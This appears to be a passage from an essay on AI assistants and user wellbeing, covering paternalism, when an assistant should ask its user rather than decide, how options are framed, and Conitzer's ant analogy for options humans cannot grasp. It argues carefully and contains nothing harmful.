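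Two objections are harder to answer. First, people disagree about what a good assistant does, and some would be furious if theirs waited until Friday to send an email. If the standards depend on what the user likes, the assistant has to learn her preferences after all. Second, Tan and colleagues imagine many AI systems with different roles. If one system coaches the tennis player and another looks after her health, each could do its job perfectly and they could still give her conflicting advice about Saturday.

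### Is this paternalistic?

Someone is paternalistic if they interfere with a person's choices for that person's own good. Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent who won't always give a child candy. This doesn't help them answer the charge of paternalism, because the tennis player is an adult. Their comparisons with mentors and therapists are better, since adults choose those people and can leave them.

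Their main reply is that users choose the mode, can see the reasons for any disagreement and can always overrule it. They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings, labels and screen design can still steer people. They want someone to audit those too.

Anthropic relies on what people have generally learned about being a good presence in someone's life. Most people consider flattery and manipulation harmful and moralising disrespectful, and they value honesty and support for their growth. This gives Claude some guidance without a full theory of the good life, but Claude can still easily misjudge individuals. For example, one player may hear "You'll regret this" as a sign that her coach cares, while another may hear it as a lecture.

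Denton and colleagues leave the question more open. They say that developers shouldn't replace people's immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare, and that ideas of wellbeing differ between cultures.

Defenders can also point out that ordinary assistants aren't neutral. An assistant trained for approval may talk the tennis player out of the tournament just by being sympathetic. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that assistants wouldn't influence users if training stayed as it is. But it doesn't justify any particular alternative, since an assistant can steer her badly either toward the tournament or away from it.

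The most important distinction is probably between disagreeing with someone and refusing to do what they ask. A friend who says "Are you sure? You wanted this so much" isn't being paternalistic, but one who hides your phone so that you can't withdraw probably is, unless you asked her to. Anthropic, like Anderson and colleagues, mostly wants assistants to behave like the first friend. The distinction becomes less reassuring as assistants become more persuasive, because if a superintelligent assistant could change someone's mind whenever it disagreed with them, it would never have to refuse them anything.

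### Letting the person choose

The simplest proposal is to show the person the trade-off and let her choose. The assistant could tell the tennis player that withdrawing would give her a quiet weekend but probably lose her a place on the team, that playing would do the opposite, and that the organisers still have room in the doubles. It would then do what she says. The assistant doesn't need to weight her values or have a theory of wellbeing, and if the options are on a par, she can decide by committing to one.

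Asking the person is usually right for big decisions. But an assistant that ran much of someone's life might make 200 small decisions a day, and spending a minute asking about each would take more than three hours. People who value calm would hate this most, so asking would damage one of the values it was meant to protect.

The assistant therefore has to choose when to ask. Suppose it has a chance *p* of choosing wrongly, a mistake would cost her *L*, and asking costs her *c*. It should ask if

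*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose asking her takes two minutes. If there is a 10% chance that the assistant books the wrong court, and changing the booking takes ten minutes, the expected loss from not asking is one minute, so it should just book. If there is a 5% chance that she would regret withdrawing, and she would give up 100 hours to undo it, the expected loss is equivalent to five hours, so it should ask. The assistant needs only a rough idea of what matters to her to make these comparisons, but it can't avoid learning her values altogether by leaving every choice to her.

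The assistant also has to describe the options. "You would miss your best chance of making the team" and "You would finally get a weekend off" can both be true, and whichever she reads last may influence her more. The assistant could present the options in a different order on another day and see whether her answer changes. If it does, she probably hasn't decided yet.

Even with a perfect description, some choices aren't hers alone. If her doubles partner has already paid for a hotel, the partner has an interest in what she does. Anderson and colleagues say that current training mostly ignores effects on people outside the conversation, and showing the user her own trade-offs wouldn't fix that.

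### Options that people can't understand

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer raises the deeper problem that a superintelligence may have options that we could never have thought of and that our concepts may not fit. Nobody can give a direct example of an option that humans couldn't imagine, so he illustrates the problem with fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants.

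In one memoir, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information, which is roughly what an assistant does when it explains the options and leaves the choice to its user. They tell the ants where to find food and where predators are. But when a fungus strikes, they can't explain infectious disease to the ants, so the ants die. In another memoir, the humans are allowed to act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

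Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. In one story, the humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the ants. The ants couldn't have foreseen this and can't understand it afterwards. In another, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature.

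The analogy may exaggerate the problem. Unlike ants, the tennis player can ask questions, and she often needs to know only what an option would do to things she cares about. A child can agree to a vaccination without knowing any immunology if someone explains that it will hurt for a moment and stop her getting ill. Conitzer considers whether humans could learn to understand anything important with enough help. He finds this more plausible than the idea that intelligence can't go much beyond ours, but doesn't see how we could be confident of it.

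Simple explanations don't help when it's unclear how a person's value applies to an option. Conitzer mentions people who care about what happens to ghosts. An AI that knows there are no ghosts can't give those people what they want, and it isn't clear what they would want instead. "Real competition" might turn out to be a little like that. The tennis player knows what it means now, but a superintelligence might offer her a new kind of contest in which it's unclear whether she has what she would call a real opponent.

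She could protect herself by limiting her assistant to options she understands, but then, like the ants, she might miss something wonderful. Or she could give it more freedom in some areas than in others. She might well let it cure a disease by a method she could never understand, because she knows what it is to be ill and to get better. She would find it much harder to approve a change to what she means by winning.
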